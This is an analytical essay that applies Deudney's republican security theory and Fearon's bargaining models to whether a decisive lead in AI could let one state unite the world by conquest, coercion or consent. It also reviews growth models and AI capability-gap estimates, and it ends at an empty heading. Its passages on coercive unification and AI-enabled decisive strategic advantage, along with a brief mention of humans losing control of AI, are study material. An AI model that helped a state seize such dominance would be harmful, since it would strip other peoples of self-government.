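# AI advantage and the unification of states: hegemony, conquest or union by consent

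## Why shared vulnerability is expected to end interstate anarchy

Interstate anarchy is the condition of states that have no government above them. It can be peaceful, as it is between Japan and Brazil. Political theorists have long asked whether people can be safe under anarchy, and nuclear weapons made the question urgent. Adherents of security materialism hold that geography and destructive technology determine which political arrangements can keep people safe. In their view, once states can destroy one another quickly and cannot defend themselves, life without a common government becomes intolerable. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, developed a version of this argument in *Bounding Power* (2007), where he describes a union in which states restrain one another with no ruler over them. Deudney assumes that every state is vulnerable. A state with a large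 enough lead in AI might cease to be vulnerable while its rivals remained so, and might then unite the others under its rule.

Deudney calls his account republican security theory. In an interview with Theory Talks, *Theory Talk #60*, he explained that by republics he means political associations that rest on popular sovereignty and whose members limit one another's power. The book's title is a pun on the same idea, that violent power grows by leaps and bounds and people have to find ways to bind it.

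### Anarchy, hierarchy and negarchy

Anarchy is the absence of an authority that can give orders. Boats on a lake with no harbour authority are in anarchy, even if the skippers are considerate and never collide. In a hierarchy, one authority commands and the others obey. Realists, who explain world politics by the competition of states for power and security, treat every government as a hierarchy, so they place all political orders on a line from pure anarchy to pure hierarchy. Deudney turns the line into a triangle by adding negarchy, a term he coined for an order in which the members restrain one another through binding institutions. For example, two business partners have a small negarchy if neither can give the other orders and their bank honours only cheques that both have signed, so that neither can empty the account alone.

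Violence interdependence is the degree to which separate groups can violently harm each other, given geography and weapons. Two families on farms a day's walk apart can do each other very little harm. If the same families lived in adjoining wooden houses, either could burn the other out with a match, however friendly they were. According to security materialism, the families would need a common fire code and someone to enforce it in the adjoining houses but not on the farms. The difference comes from timber and distance, whatever the families' character.

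### From weapons to government

In the Theory Talks interview, Deudney distinguishes four degrees of violence interdependence: absent, weak, strong and intense. Oceans and mountains lower it by keeping groups apart, and technology raises it by increasing destructive force, range and speed.

Deudney's central claim is that when violence interdependence is intense, the last of the four degrees, anarchy is incompatible with security and people need what he calls substantive government. He names this condition "first anarchy". Where violence interdependence is weak or strong, anarchy may be nasty at times but people can live with it, and he calls this "second anarchy". *The Long View*, a review of the book, explains the pair as the state of nature among individuals and the state of nature among the governments they form, which is how it looked for most of history. But Deudney draws the line by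 the intensity of the danger, so states can slide from second anarchy into first simply because their weapons have improved, without any change in their legal relations. He complains that both main schools of international theory have lost sight of this variable, since realists write about violence but leave out interdependence, and liberals do the reverse.

So far the argument could justify a dictator, since a single ruler over the adjoining houses would stop the arson. Deudney rejects that conclusion because an unchecked ruler is as unrestrained as an armed neighbour. In the first chapter of *Bounding Power* he writes that "insecurity results from the absence of restraint on violent power", and that governments can "pose as severe a security threat as first anarchy". Extreme anarchy and extreme hierarchy both fail to put adequate limits on violence against the human body. The remaining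 option is an order in which the holders of violent power check one another, extended over the whole area where violence interdependence is intense.

That area has grown. The sequence in Deudney's *Bounding Power* begins with the Greek polis, a city and its surrounding fields, whose inhabitants lived within easy reach of one another's weapons. James Madison and his contemporaries recombined older devices for restraining power so that a republic could govern a much larger territory, and Deudney cites the American union of 1787 as an example of negarchy. Railways, steamships, the telegraph, submarines and aircraft then shrank distances. By the end of the Second World War, industrial warfare had overwhelmed states the size of France or Germany and left two of continental size, the United States and the Soviet Union. Thermonuclear warheads on ballistic missiles removed even the protection of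 a continent. According to the book's publisher, Princeton University Press, the sequence ends with the claim that "mutually restraining world government is now necessary for security".

The history fits the claim that government has to grow with the reach of weapons. It is much weaker evidence that the larger government will be one of mutual restraint, because states have mostly grown through one group gaining military dominance within a region and subordinating the rest, as Deudney (2016) acknowledges in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*.

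Needing a government also does not guarantee that states will get one. Deudney forecasts that worldwide intensity should lead either to a catastrophic war or to an exit from anarchy. He once hoped that a limited use of nuclear weapons would shock states into reform. By 2016 he thought it might as easily set off more arms racing and more nuclear use.

### Is nuclear anarchy intolerable?

Many scholars stop well short of this conclusion. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, sorts answers to the "nuclear-political question" (which political arrangements can preserve security and liberty in the nuclear age) into repair, reform and revolution. Repairers regard the bomb as just another weapon and would leave states and war as they were, with better strategy. Reformers rely on deterrence, the expectation that attacking would be suicidal, and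 add arms control to stabilize it. They want to keep interstate anarchy but moderate it. Revolutionists, including Deudney, think the interstate order itself has to change. Their view dominated from 1945 to about 1960, faded as the superpowers came to rely on deterrence, and gained ground again from the mid-1980s with research on what a nuclear war would do to the biosphere. It still has adherents, such as Lewis-Jones (2025), who in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* describes the threat of nuclear war as an emergency for humanity that the liberal international order has not addressed.

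Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist of the late twentieth century, made a serious case against this view. He held that the fear of nuclear war prevents it, and that a world full of nuclear-armed states would never see one. If he was right, anarchy can be tolerable even when violence interdependence is intense, and Deudney's central claim is false for nuclear weapons, the very weapons that seem to prove it. The decades since 1945 without a nuclear exchange support Waltz only slightly, because a run of that length would also be expected if the risk were low but real. At an assumed risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a century without nuclear war is about 37 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent a year it is about 90 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth. Deudney concedes in the Theory Talks interview that there are no good grounds for confident estimates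 of how likely nuclear use is or what would follow it, and that the foundations of every major position are weaker than they ought to be. His case is strongest as a judgement about how much unmeasured risk to accept, and for how long.

### A world state or a union of restraint

Those who agree that interstate anarchy has to end disagree about what should replace it. The main alternative to Deudney's union is a world state in the sense defined by the German sociologist Max Weber, for whom a state holds a monopoly of legitimate force. Craig defends this answer in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*. He takes his definition from the theorist Alexander Wendt, whose own argument is that the struggle for recognition makes a world state inevitable. Such a state would have a monopoly of force, which its subjects, the nations of the world, would regard as legitimate. It would be sovereign, able to make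 law and enforce it on everyone, and it could act as a single agent. Craig builds his case on the monopoly of force alone. He argues that a world government that left war-making weapons in other hands could not compel a nuclear power to obey it, and that sooner or later the two would fight or the government would collapse. Wendt calls this the problem of "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers".

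Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of his generation, reached the same position, although in 1947 he had written of a world state as a potential "totalitarian monster". Thermonuclear bombs, long-range missiles and the crises of the Cold War changed his mind, and by 1960, on Craig's account, he had concluded that only a single world state could reliably end the danger. He reasoned that because a handful of hidden missiles can decide a war, no government will give up its own weapons until it is certain that its rivals have done the same, and only an authority able to inspect and coerce everyone can provide that certainty. He therefore considered complete disarmament and world government practically the same thing. But he saw no way to achieve either, since neither superpower would submit to a stronger body while their contest for power lasted, and he rejected both unilateral American disarmament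 and a war to conquer the Soviet Union and found the world state by force. He continued to recommend diplomacy and limited arms control.

Deudney makes two objections to a world state. One is moral and follows from his view of hierarchy. Governments have killed people on an enormous scale, which he calls "death by state", and a world state meant to protect people from violence could do the same. If it became a tyranny and held the only serious weapons on Earth, it would have no outside power to fear, and its subjects could neither flee nor seek help abroad.

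The other objection is that a world government would not need the centralised, hierarchical shape that states acquired largely through preparing to fight one another. With no neighbours, it would need no foreign policy and no army facing outward, so its founders could withhold the equipment that makes tyranny possible. Deudney has in mind a set of increasingly authoritative mutual restraints, along with the "demobilisation" and "deceleration" of nuclear forces, which means fewer weapons at the ready and more time before anyone can fire them. Luis Cabrera, who interviewed him in 2016, mentions one proposal from the book, that a global agency would hold part of the launch codes and release them only under certain conditions. No national leader could then launch alone, and the agency, with no weapons of its own, could not rule the states.

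Craig's strongest reply is that a union with no outside enemies would still have to guard against its own members, any of which might hide a bomb. Bombs are small and easy to conceal, and one in the wrong hands would threaten the union's survival, so the union would need inspectors who can enter any building and forces that can act on what they find. It is hard to see how those powers would stay modest. Having no outside enemies does remove one reason for a centralised state, but the need to police hidden weapons remains, which weakens Deudney's second objection. Craig adds that only the United States was able to organise such a union, so Russia and China would see it as American rule under another name.

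His first objection still stands. Craig himself grants, as Morgenthau had, that preventing tyranny would be the challenge in building a world state, and showing that the state is necessary does not answer that objection. Arms control is the nearest thing to negarchy among nuclear powers, but its record does not strongly support either side. The superpowers negotiated test bans, limits on missiles and, at the end of the Cold War, substantial cuts, which is more reciprocal restraint than rivals had managed in most of earlier history. Much of it has broken down since about the turn of the century. Deudney blames states for failing to persist with measures that worked, while a Weberian would say that measures any great power can drop at will never amounted to a government.

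### Conquest and the assumption of equal exposure

Either kind of world government could come about through union by consent, in which states agree to join a common government and keep a share of control over it. States could also come under common direction without their agreement, through hegemony or conquest. In hegemony, one state sets the terms for others that remain formally independent. In conquest, one state takes over the government of others by force or the threat of it. Writers on advanced AI use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. A state with such a lead could attempt hegemony or conquest on a world scale.

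Deudney considered this route, but in the 2016 interview he argues that it is now closed. Larger states used to form, he notes, when a balance of power broke down and the strongest party absorbed the rest. Nuclear weapons and the wide diffusion of other means of violence have since made it easier for states to destroy one another and harder for them to conquer one another. He calls this perverse because the weapons that make it necessary to leave anarchy also obstruct the usual way of leaving it. Fear of outsiders was the other traditional reason for groups to consolidate. The lack of an outside enemy helps his case for a union without a state, but it also removes this second reason to unite, so he relies on agreement on mutual restraint.

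This argument depends on a forecast about technology. Deudney says the strong asymmetries of violent power that a conqueror would need "are not likely to re-emerge on the terrestrial Earth". He specifies "terrestrial" because he allows one exception. A state that controlled the space around the Earth and stationed weapons there to strike downward would be the planet's dominant military power and in effect its sovereign, even if not in law. A new technology could therefore, in principle, make unification by conquest possible again. His expectation of a union by consent holds only while no state has found such a technology, and while even the strongest state must accept restraints on itself because it has no other protection from the rest.

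## How unequal vulnerability decides between union and conquest

Suppose that one of the two families in the adjoining wooden houses rebuilds in stone. A fire can still kill everyone in the wooden house, but the family in the stone house no longer has much to fear. It doesn't need a fire code for its own safety, and if it wants the neighbours' garden, it can threaten to burn their house down unless they hand it over.

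Violence interdependence has a level (how much harm is possible) and a distribution (who can do that harm to whom). Deudney's four degrees, from absent to intense, measure only the level. That was enough for the later Cold War, because the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other no matter who struck first.

Deudney argues that the level of vulnerability affects whether anarchy is tolerable. How that vulnerability is distributed affects how anarchy ends. If each side can ruin the other, neither can dictate terms, so any common government must be one that both accept. If only one side is vulnerable, the other can impose a common government by threat without accepting any restraint on itself.

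Deudney's theory can account for this case, though he does not expect it to arise. In *Geopolitics as theory* he argues that geography and technology determine which "mode of protection" works. In the real-state mode, a government seeks safety by concentrating violent power and using it. The federal-republican mode relies on mutual restraint, which he recommends for nuclear forces. He told Theory Talks that the real-state mode works only where the means of violence are scarce and slow, and that it fails with nuclear weapons, which are abundant and fast. But a state needs protection only from violence that can reach it. A state that could destroy or stop its rivals' missiles would face scarce violence again, and concentrated force would protect it well. Its rivals would still be vulnerable to nuclear attack, so the two sides would want different kinds of order.

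### The missing account of the process

In a 2008 review of Deudney's *Bounding Power*, Takashi Inoguchi objected that the book does not make clear how the world would reach the union it describes. He asked how states could do so "while avoiding too much violence and too stiffening a hierarchy", since avoiding both is the whole aim of republican security theory. He suggested that the United States might lead, but that it might do so as Elizabeth I did, who on his account established absolutism by weakening the medieval powers around her.

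Deudney concedes much of this. In the Theory Talks interview, he says that leaving anarchy on a global scale is essentially unprecedented and that even the best inherited theory offers little insight into it. This gap weakens his argument only slightly while mutual vulnerability rules out conquest. It becomes serious when vulnerability is unequal, because a conqueror could also meet the need for a common government. We therefore cannot tell from the need alone whether to expect union or conquest.

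### A bargain with unequal threats

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when both know that war will damage them and they could settle beforehand. He imagines two players dividing $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less the $20), so any split from 31/69 to 69/31 leaves both better off than a fight. If one player instead has a 90 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth $70 to that player and minus $10 to the other. Both still prefer some deals to fighting, but all of those deals give the stronger player at least $70. Superiority changes the terms of the settlement but does not by itself explain why anyone would fight.

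The same reasoning applies to a union of states. The values in the following example are stipulations that illustrate the logic, and they estimate nothing about real countries. For state A, sole rule over both states is worth 100, an equal union 45, continued anarchy 30, and a war in which state B retaliates −200. Let q be the chance that B manages to retaliate if A attacks. If B fails to, A gets sole rule. An attack is then worth

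100 × (1 − q) − 200 × q = 100 − 300q.

This beats the equal union when q is below about 18 per cent, and anarchy when q is below about 23 per cent. So with these values, A would accept a one-in-six chance of catastrophic retaliation to gain sole rule.

If retaliation would do A 1,000 in harm instead of 200, an attack beats the equal union only when q is below 5 per cent. The more destructive B's weapons are, the fewer of them have to survive to deter A, and the more unequal vulnerability has to be before A gains more from conquest than from union. How far AI could lower q for real nuclear forces is a separate, technical question.

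So far A has had to choose between attacking and sharing equally, but the two states can also bargain. Suppose that q is 10 per cent, that B also values a war with retaliation at −200 and being conquered without retaliating at 0, and that B has no useful attack of its own. A's attack is now worth 70 to A and −20 to B. The union is worth 90 in total, and we assume that this stays the same however the members divide it. A will not accept less than 70, which leaves 20 for B. B would accept 20, because the alternative is −20.

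Yet B had 30 under anarchy. It would rather refuse the union and keep that 30, but A prefers attacking (70) to leaving things as they are (30), so A would attack if B refused. B can therefore keep at most 20. If A bargained harder, it could push B down to nothing, and B would still do better by signing than by fighting.

| Chance that B retaliates (q) | Value of attacking, to A | Most that B can keep in a union worth 90 |
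|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 60 |
| 15% | 55 | 35 |
| 10% | 70 | 20 |
| 5% | 85 | 5 |
| 2% | 94 | No split satisfies A |

At 25 per cent, A prefers anarchy to attacking. Each state can then refuse any union that gives it less than 30, and an equal split is a natural compromise. Below about 13 per cent, B is worse off in the union than under anarchy. Below about 3 per cent, A would reject even the whole value of the union and insist on sole rule, which B might well concede without fighting.

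Over much of the range, then, superiority would probably lead to an unequal union that looks voluntary. B's government would sign a treaty and perhaps send delegates to a common assembly, without any fighting. One way to tell such a union from a free one is to ask whether B would have joined if A had been unable to attack. Here B would not have, because it gets 20 in the union and would get 30 under anarchy. The payoffs don't determine whether a signature obtained this way counts as consent, which is a question about legitimacy.

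Equal vulnerability is not enough for Deudney's union either. Fearon describes two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a gunfight. They are equally vulnerable, but whoever is shot first cannot shoot back. In the numerical example, this corresponds to q being 10 per cent on both sides. Each state can then expect 70 from attacking first, and a union worth 90 cannot give 70 to both. Mutual restraint requires that a state can still retaliate after being attacked, so a technology that made every arsenal easy to destroy would undermine the union even if it gave no state a lead.

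According to Fearon, no peace can sustain itself when striking first improves a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of what is at stake. He doubts that real states have often been in this position. European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first in July 1914, but they had already lived at peace with the same weapons for some time. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of possible settlements and so make other causes of war harder to contain.

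### Promises that later power can break

The 70/20 split works only if both states expect it to last. In a commitment problem, a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. This can happen without malice on either side. In Fearon's model, the states understand each other's motives perfectly, but no higher authority can enforce their agreements.

His model of a rising state shows how this can lead to war. Two states, A and B, divide a stake worth 1 in every period, for ever. Suppose that A has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today but an 80 per cent chance from the next period on. Suppose also that each state values a gain one period later at nine-tenths of the same gain now, and that war reduces B's payoff by 1. Holding the whole stake for ever is then worth 10, so fighting today is worth 4 to B (half of 10, less 1). Both states would prefer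 an even split for ever, worth 5 to each, but A cannot bind itself to that split. From the next period, A will be strong enough to demand 0.9 of the stake, and B will be better off giving way than fighting. The most A can offer B is therefore all of today's stake, worth 1, and 0.1 in each later period, worth another 0.9 today. This total of 1.9 is less than the 4 that B expects from fighting now, so B attacks.

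In general, B attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c is B's cost of war, and δ is the weight the states give to the next period. A large enough cost, such as that of a nuclear exchange, can still deter B. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects to be invaded. He sees some of this in 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been worthless because Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy once Russia was stronger. He does not claim that this logic alone caused the war.

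A state that is pulling ahead in AI would have the same difficulty if it promised to share power or wealth afterwards. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Treaties hold today partly because a state that breaks one loses trade and military partners. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore those losses, so other countries could rely only on its goodwill, and they may consider attacking before it gains that advantage. The post suggests two remedies. One is reliable lie detection, which could show that leaders mean to keep the treaties they sign. Its value is limited because a sincere leader can still change course when breaking the treaty becomes tempting, or lose office to someone who promised nothing. The other is an AI that refuses to help its own government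 disempower other nations. This comes closer to a commitment because it would remove the means of breaking the promise, but only if the government cannot retrain or replace the system and its rivals can verify this.

The problem also arises when the leader expects its lead to shrink. Suppose that q is 10 per cent today, but that B is hardening its forces and will raise q back to 25 per cent within a few years. A can insist on 70 now but will probably have to settle for about 45 later. B could promise to leave A its 70 permanently, but after catching up it would have no reason to keep its word. A is now the declining state in Fearon's model and is tempted to attack while it can. A lead that everyone expects to be brief may therefore be more dangerous than one that looks permanent. Instead of attacking, A might demand a union with permanent limits on B's weapons and AI, so that B could never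 reopen the terms.

Those limits would put B in an awkward position. Once B has disarmed, q is zero and sole rule is worth 100 to A, so B can't make A keep its promise to leave it 20. Fearon discusses concessions like this, in which what one side gives up is a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

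States can escape the trap if power can be transferred in small steps. Fearon finds that war results only when the smallest possible transfer would shift the military odds sharply, because otherwise the states can adjust the terms as they go. A rising state can also give away some of its new strength to seem less threatening. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains. This suggests that A and B should disarm in small matched steps, with B keeping some leverage over A throughout. Deudney's proposal that a global agency hold part of the launch codes would help B keep that leverage, if those codes included A's and A had no other way to win.

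Although only one government can hold a monopoly of force, it seems that states could divide a world government's offices, revenues and vetoes in many ways. The hard part would be to assure the weaker states that the strongest will respect the division once it no longer has to. Fearon is sceptical that stakes are often indivisible, since princes used to buy, sell and partition land, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that supposed cases of indivisible stakes are really commitment problems.

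### What the example leaves out

In the example, both states know q. Real governments would have to guess it, and their guesses could differ widely. If A puts q at 5 per cent, it values an attack at 85 and demands nearly the whole union. If B puts q at 25 per cent, it thinks an attack is worth only 25 to A, less than anarchy, so it takes the threat for a bluff and refuses. They then fight a war they would have avoided if they had agreed on q. AI may make such disagreements common. As *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out, satellites can show how many data centres a country has, but outsiders can hardly tell what runs inside them.

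A could try to prove its superiority, but doing so might forfeit the advantage. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of their forces, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it might have lost the chance to do so. A state that knew how to disable its rival's missiles would be in the same position, since a demonstration would show the rival what to repair. This counts against the prediction of a quiet, unequal union, which depends on B believing the threat. More generally, Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The example of A and B can therefore show the general effect of superiority, but not what two particular governments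 will do.

There are also more than two states. If A had to disarm five nuclear rivals at once, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of retaliating, the chance that at least one would retaliate would be about 23 per cent. An attack would then be worth about 32 to A, less than an equal union and barely more than anarchy. But being numerous protects the weaker states much less if their chances of retaliating are linked. They might well be, because a method that finds one country's submarines would probably find another's.

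The example also treats each state as a single person. Fearon makes the same assumption for the sake of argument, though he considers it very important in practice that leaders can enjoy a war's gains while soldiers and citizens bear its losses. A ruler with a deep bunker may count retaliation as a loss of much less than 200. A legislature whose members live in the target cities may count it as a loss of more than 200, and may also be unwilling to pay for governing a foreign population.

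Moral restraint would lower the value A places on sole rule. The example sets this value at 100, more than twice A's share of an equal union, and much of the result depends on that choice. If A's citizens thought it wrong to rule people who had not agreed to it, or saw little to gain from it, sole rule might be worth only 40 to them. An attack would then never be better for A than an equal union, even if B had no chance of retaliating.

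## How large a lead in AI could become

In the example of states A and B, the outcome depended on q, the chance that B could still retaliate after an attack. AI could lower q for A only if A's systems were much better than B's, yet the leading American and Chinese developers are only months apart. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in *Superintelligence* (2014) how a short lead might still be enough, depending on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took decades, several projects could make the transition at the same time, but if it took days or weeks, the first would probably finish before the next one started. The first project's owner might then hold a decisive strategic advantage.

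The change could be that fast if AI took over AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and the speed of human researchers would then no longer limit progress. AI systems might also design faster chips and run the factories that make them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first developer to reach this stage would overpower everyone else. People who hold what it calls the extinction doctrine expect equally rapid progress but think humans would lose control of the AI. People who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of people's work without giving any state the means to prevail over all the others.

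Some adherents of the dominance doctrine think a very small lead could be decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, considers it plausible that "mere months" could be enough. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

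### What happens to a head start

A lead of a given number of months gives a larger advantage in capability when AI progress is faster. If AI capability doubles every T months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader's systems are 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower's. With a four-month lead and a four-month doubling time, the ratio is 2. If the doubling time fell to one month and the follower stayed four months behind, the ratio would be 16.

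If one developer starts at twice the level of another and both grow exponentially at the same rate, the difference between them grows but the ratio stays at 2. For the ratio to rise, growth itself has to speed up. This is a difficulty for the dominance doctrine as Amadori and colleagues describe it, since they speak of "exponentially compounding progress" in which any gap can only grow.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out when AI progress would accelerate by itself, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration. This depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less computing power a developer needs to train a model of given ability. If efficiency rises by 1 per cent while the number of researchers and chips stays the same, further improvements may arrive faster. If they arrive more than 1 per cent faster, progress accelerates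 by itself. If they arrive exactly 1 per cent faster, growth is exponential. If they arrive less than 1 per cent faster, the growth rate falls towards zero.

The table shows what happens to a small head start when two developers, or two countries, start at 1.1 and 1.0 and follow the same law of growth.

| Growth is proportional to | Leader and follower at the start | Leader and follower later |
|---|---|---|
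| The square root of current output | 1.1 and 1.0 | 101 and 100 |
| Current output (exponential) | 1.1 and 1.0 | 110 and 100 |
| The square of current output | 1.1 and 1.0 | 110 and 10 |

In the last row, output y grows at the rate ay², where a is a constant, so an economy that starts at y₀ reaches y₀ / (1 − ay₀t) by time t. If the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1, then at t = 0.9/a the leader is at 1.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 110 and the follower is at 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so a lead of 10 per cent has grown to eleven to one.

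In every row, the follower stays the same length of time behind the leader. In the last row, it needs 0.09/a to get from 1.0 to the leader's starting point of 1.1, and it will reach 110 the same 0.09/a after the leader did. Both sides follow the same curve, and the ratio between them depends on how steep the curve is between their positions.

The equation cannot hold for long, because it gives the leader infinite output at about 0.91/a. Some shortage would end the acceleration before then. The size of the lead therefore depends on how much the leader grows before reaching a limit, and the equation does not predict that.

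### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies the same equation to national economies. The United States produces about eight times as much as Britain, and if both grow exponentially at the same rate, that ratio stays the same. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work, could change this. A country could spend its output on building more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so its growth would keep speeding up. The largest economy would pull away from the others and could end up with more than 99 per cent of world output without attacking anyone.

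The historical evidence for this assumption is mixed. In *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* (2021), Davidson reports that world growth has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years, but that the growth rate of output per head in the most advanced economies has been constant for the past 150 years. He also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

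To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output, because the other countries can trade among themselves. The United States has about a quarter, so if it acted alone, the other three-quarters could outgrow it. Forethought suggests that a lead in AI could raise the American share above half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of 25 to 75 would become 200 to 75, or about 73 per cent of the total. The precedent is weak, because Britain started from a much smaller share, and a small share is easier to multiply than a large one. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

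Under this equation, a bloc with more than half of world output pulls far ahead of everyone else. If a bloc starts with 60 per cent of output and has no trade or exchange of ideas with the rest of the world, then by the time it has grown a hundredfold, the others have grown only about threefold, and the bloc produces 98 per cent of the total.

But no country can make everything it needs. Chip production, for instance, depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can currently build. Davidson argues that the leader could accept a temporary loss. If a break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of world output and, with output doubling every year or faster, would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. This assumes that the break hurts both sides about equally, but a leader that lacked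 one essential machine might lose far more than the countries that had it.

He also considers whether members of a bloc would fear setting a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 equals leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country's government could prevent its regions from splitting off. A bloc of states without a common government would have to rely on promises, so it would face the commitment problem again.

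Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Followers can adopt inventions without repeating the research, which is partly how Japan and China caught up in the twentieth century. He expects AGI to give them a further way to catch up, because American companies would have abundant mental labour but most of the world's factories and manual workers are elsewhere. It would therefore be profitable for those companies to sell AI services abroad. AI might, for example, show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, and the new robots would then be in Germany.

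To stop this, the American government would have to bar its own companies from making many of their best sales. Davidson doubts that it would do so in ordinary circumstances. He thinks this would be more likely if a small group had seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their present limits on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states. He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself.

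If others can copy any invention one year after it appears, the leader's advantage depends on how fast output grows. If output doubles every year, the leader stays twice as large as a follower that started at the same size. If output doubles every month, the same delay makes it about 4,000 times as large. Copying would therefore protect the followers only if it sped up as growth did. It might, since the followers' own AI would help them take apart and reproduce what they bought or stole.

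Davidson's essay also describes a way to make a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that was briefly ahead could claim most of the solar system's resources and keep them after others had caught up in technology. This resembles Deudney's exception for a state that controls the space around the Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take much more than 60 per cent of space, especially if other countries saw the attempt coming.

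Davidson is more doubtful that a single company could outgrow the world. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. He calculates that a company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals matched its AI would have to double its capital every month to exceed that, reaching $512 trillion. He estimates that such capital would at first double about once a year, though he has since said that more advanced AI could make a faster pace plausible.

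A country whose economy outgrew the rest of the world's might still be unable to rule the world. A nuclear power that had fallen to 1 per cent of world output could keep the missiles it already had, so greater wealth would help the leader only if it paid for a way to stop those missiles.

### How far ahead the leaders are

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In 2025 it found that this length doubled about every seven months. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for cyber tasks, using a stricter standard of 80% success. Doubling the length of task a model can complete does not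 necessarily double its usefulness to an army.

Epoch AI, another research organisation, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that multiplying the computing power behind a model by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. By that estimate, the yearly rise is equivalent to doubling computing power about every four months, although part of the rise comes from better algorithms.

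By the same index, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, according to an Epoch AI comparison of models released up to December 2025. The next table applies the formula 2^(L/T) to those three gaps. The one-month column is hypothetical.

| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
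|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 2 | 3.4 | 128 |
| 14 months | 4 | 11 | about 16,000 |

A later Epoch AI comparison, from May 2026, covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026 the best of them have been four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so their gap is also a rough check on the Chinese lag. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because at 14 points a year the leaders would need almost seven months to gain 8 points. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain that much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

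In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 explains why estimates of a lag can differ. Companies release models at intervals, so a follower's score rarely matches a leader's exactly. Analysts can measure the lag from the last leading model that scored lower, from the first that scored higher, or from a smooth trend line through all the leading models. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6. It was five months behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier American model that scored slightly higher. It also scored almost 8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later, and that gap equals nearly seven months on the trend line. Even this ranking is uncertain, because the error ranges of the two scores overlap.

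The gap looks smallest when measured by test scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart. That figure doesn't show how long the follower would need to catch up. Like the Epoch figures, it also rests mainly on released models. A developer whose AI was speeding up its own research would have good reason to keep its best systems in-house, so the real lead could grow for some time before outsiders noticed.

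The gap in hardware is much wider. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that, as of May 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent. A country with five times the computing power can run far more copies of an equally good model, which would give it far more researchers if AI does the research. The American lead in hardware may therefore matter more once AI research is automated.

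### Whether the acceleration has begun

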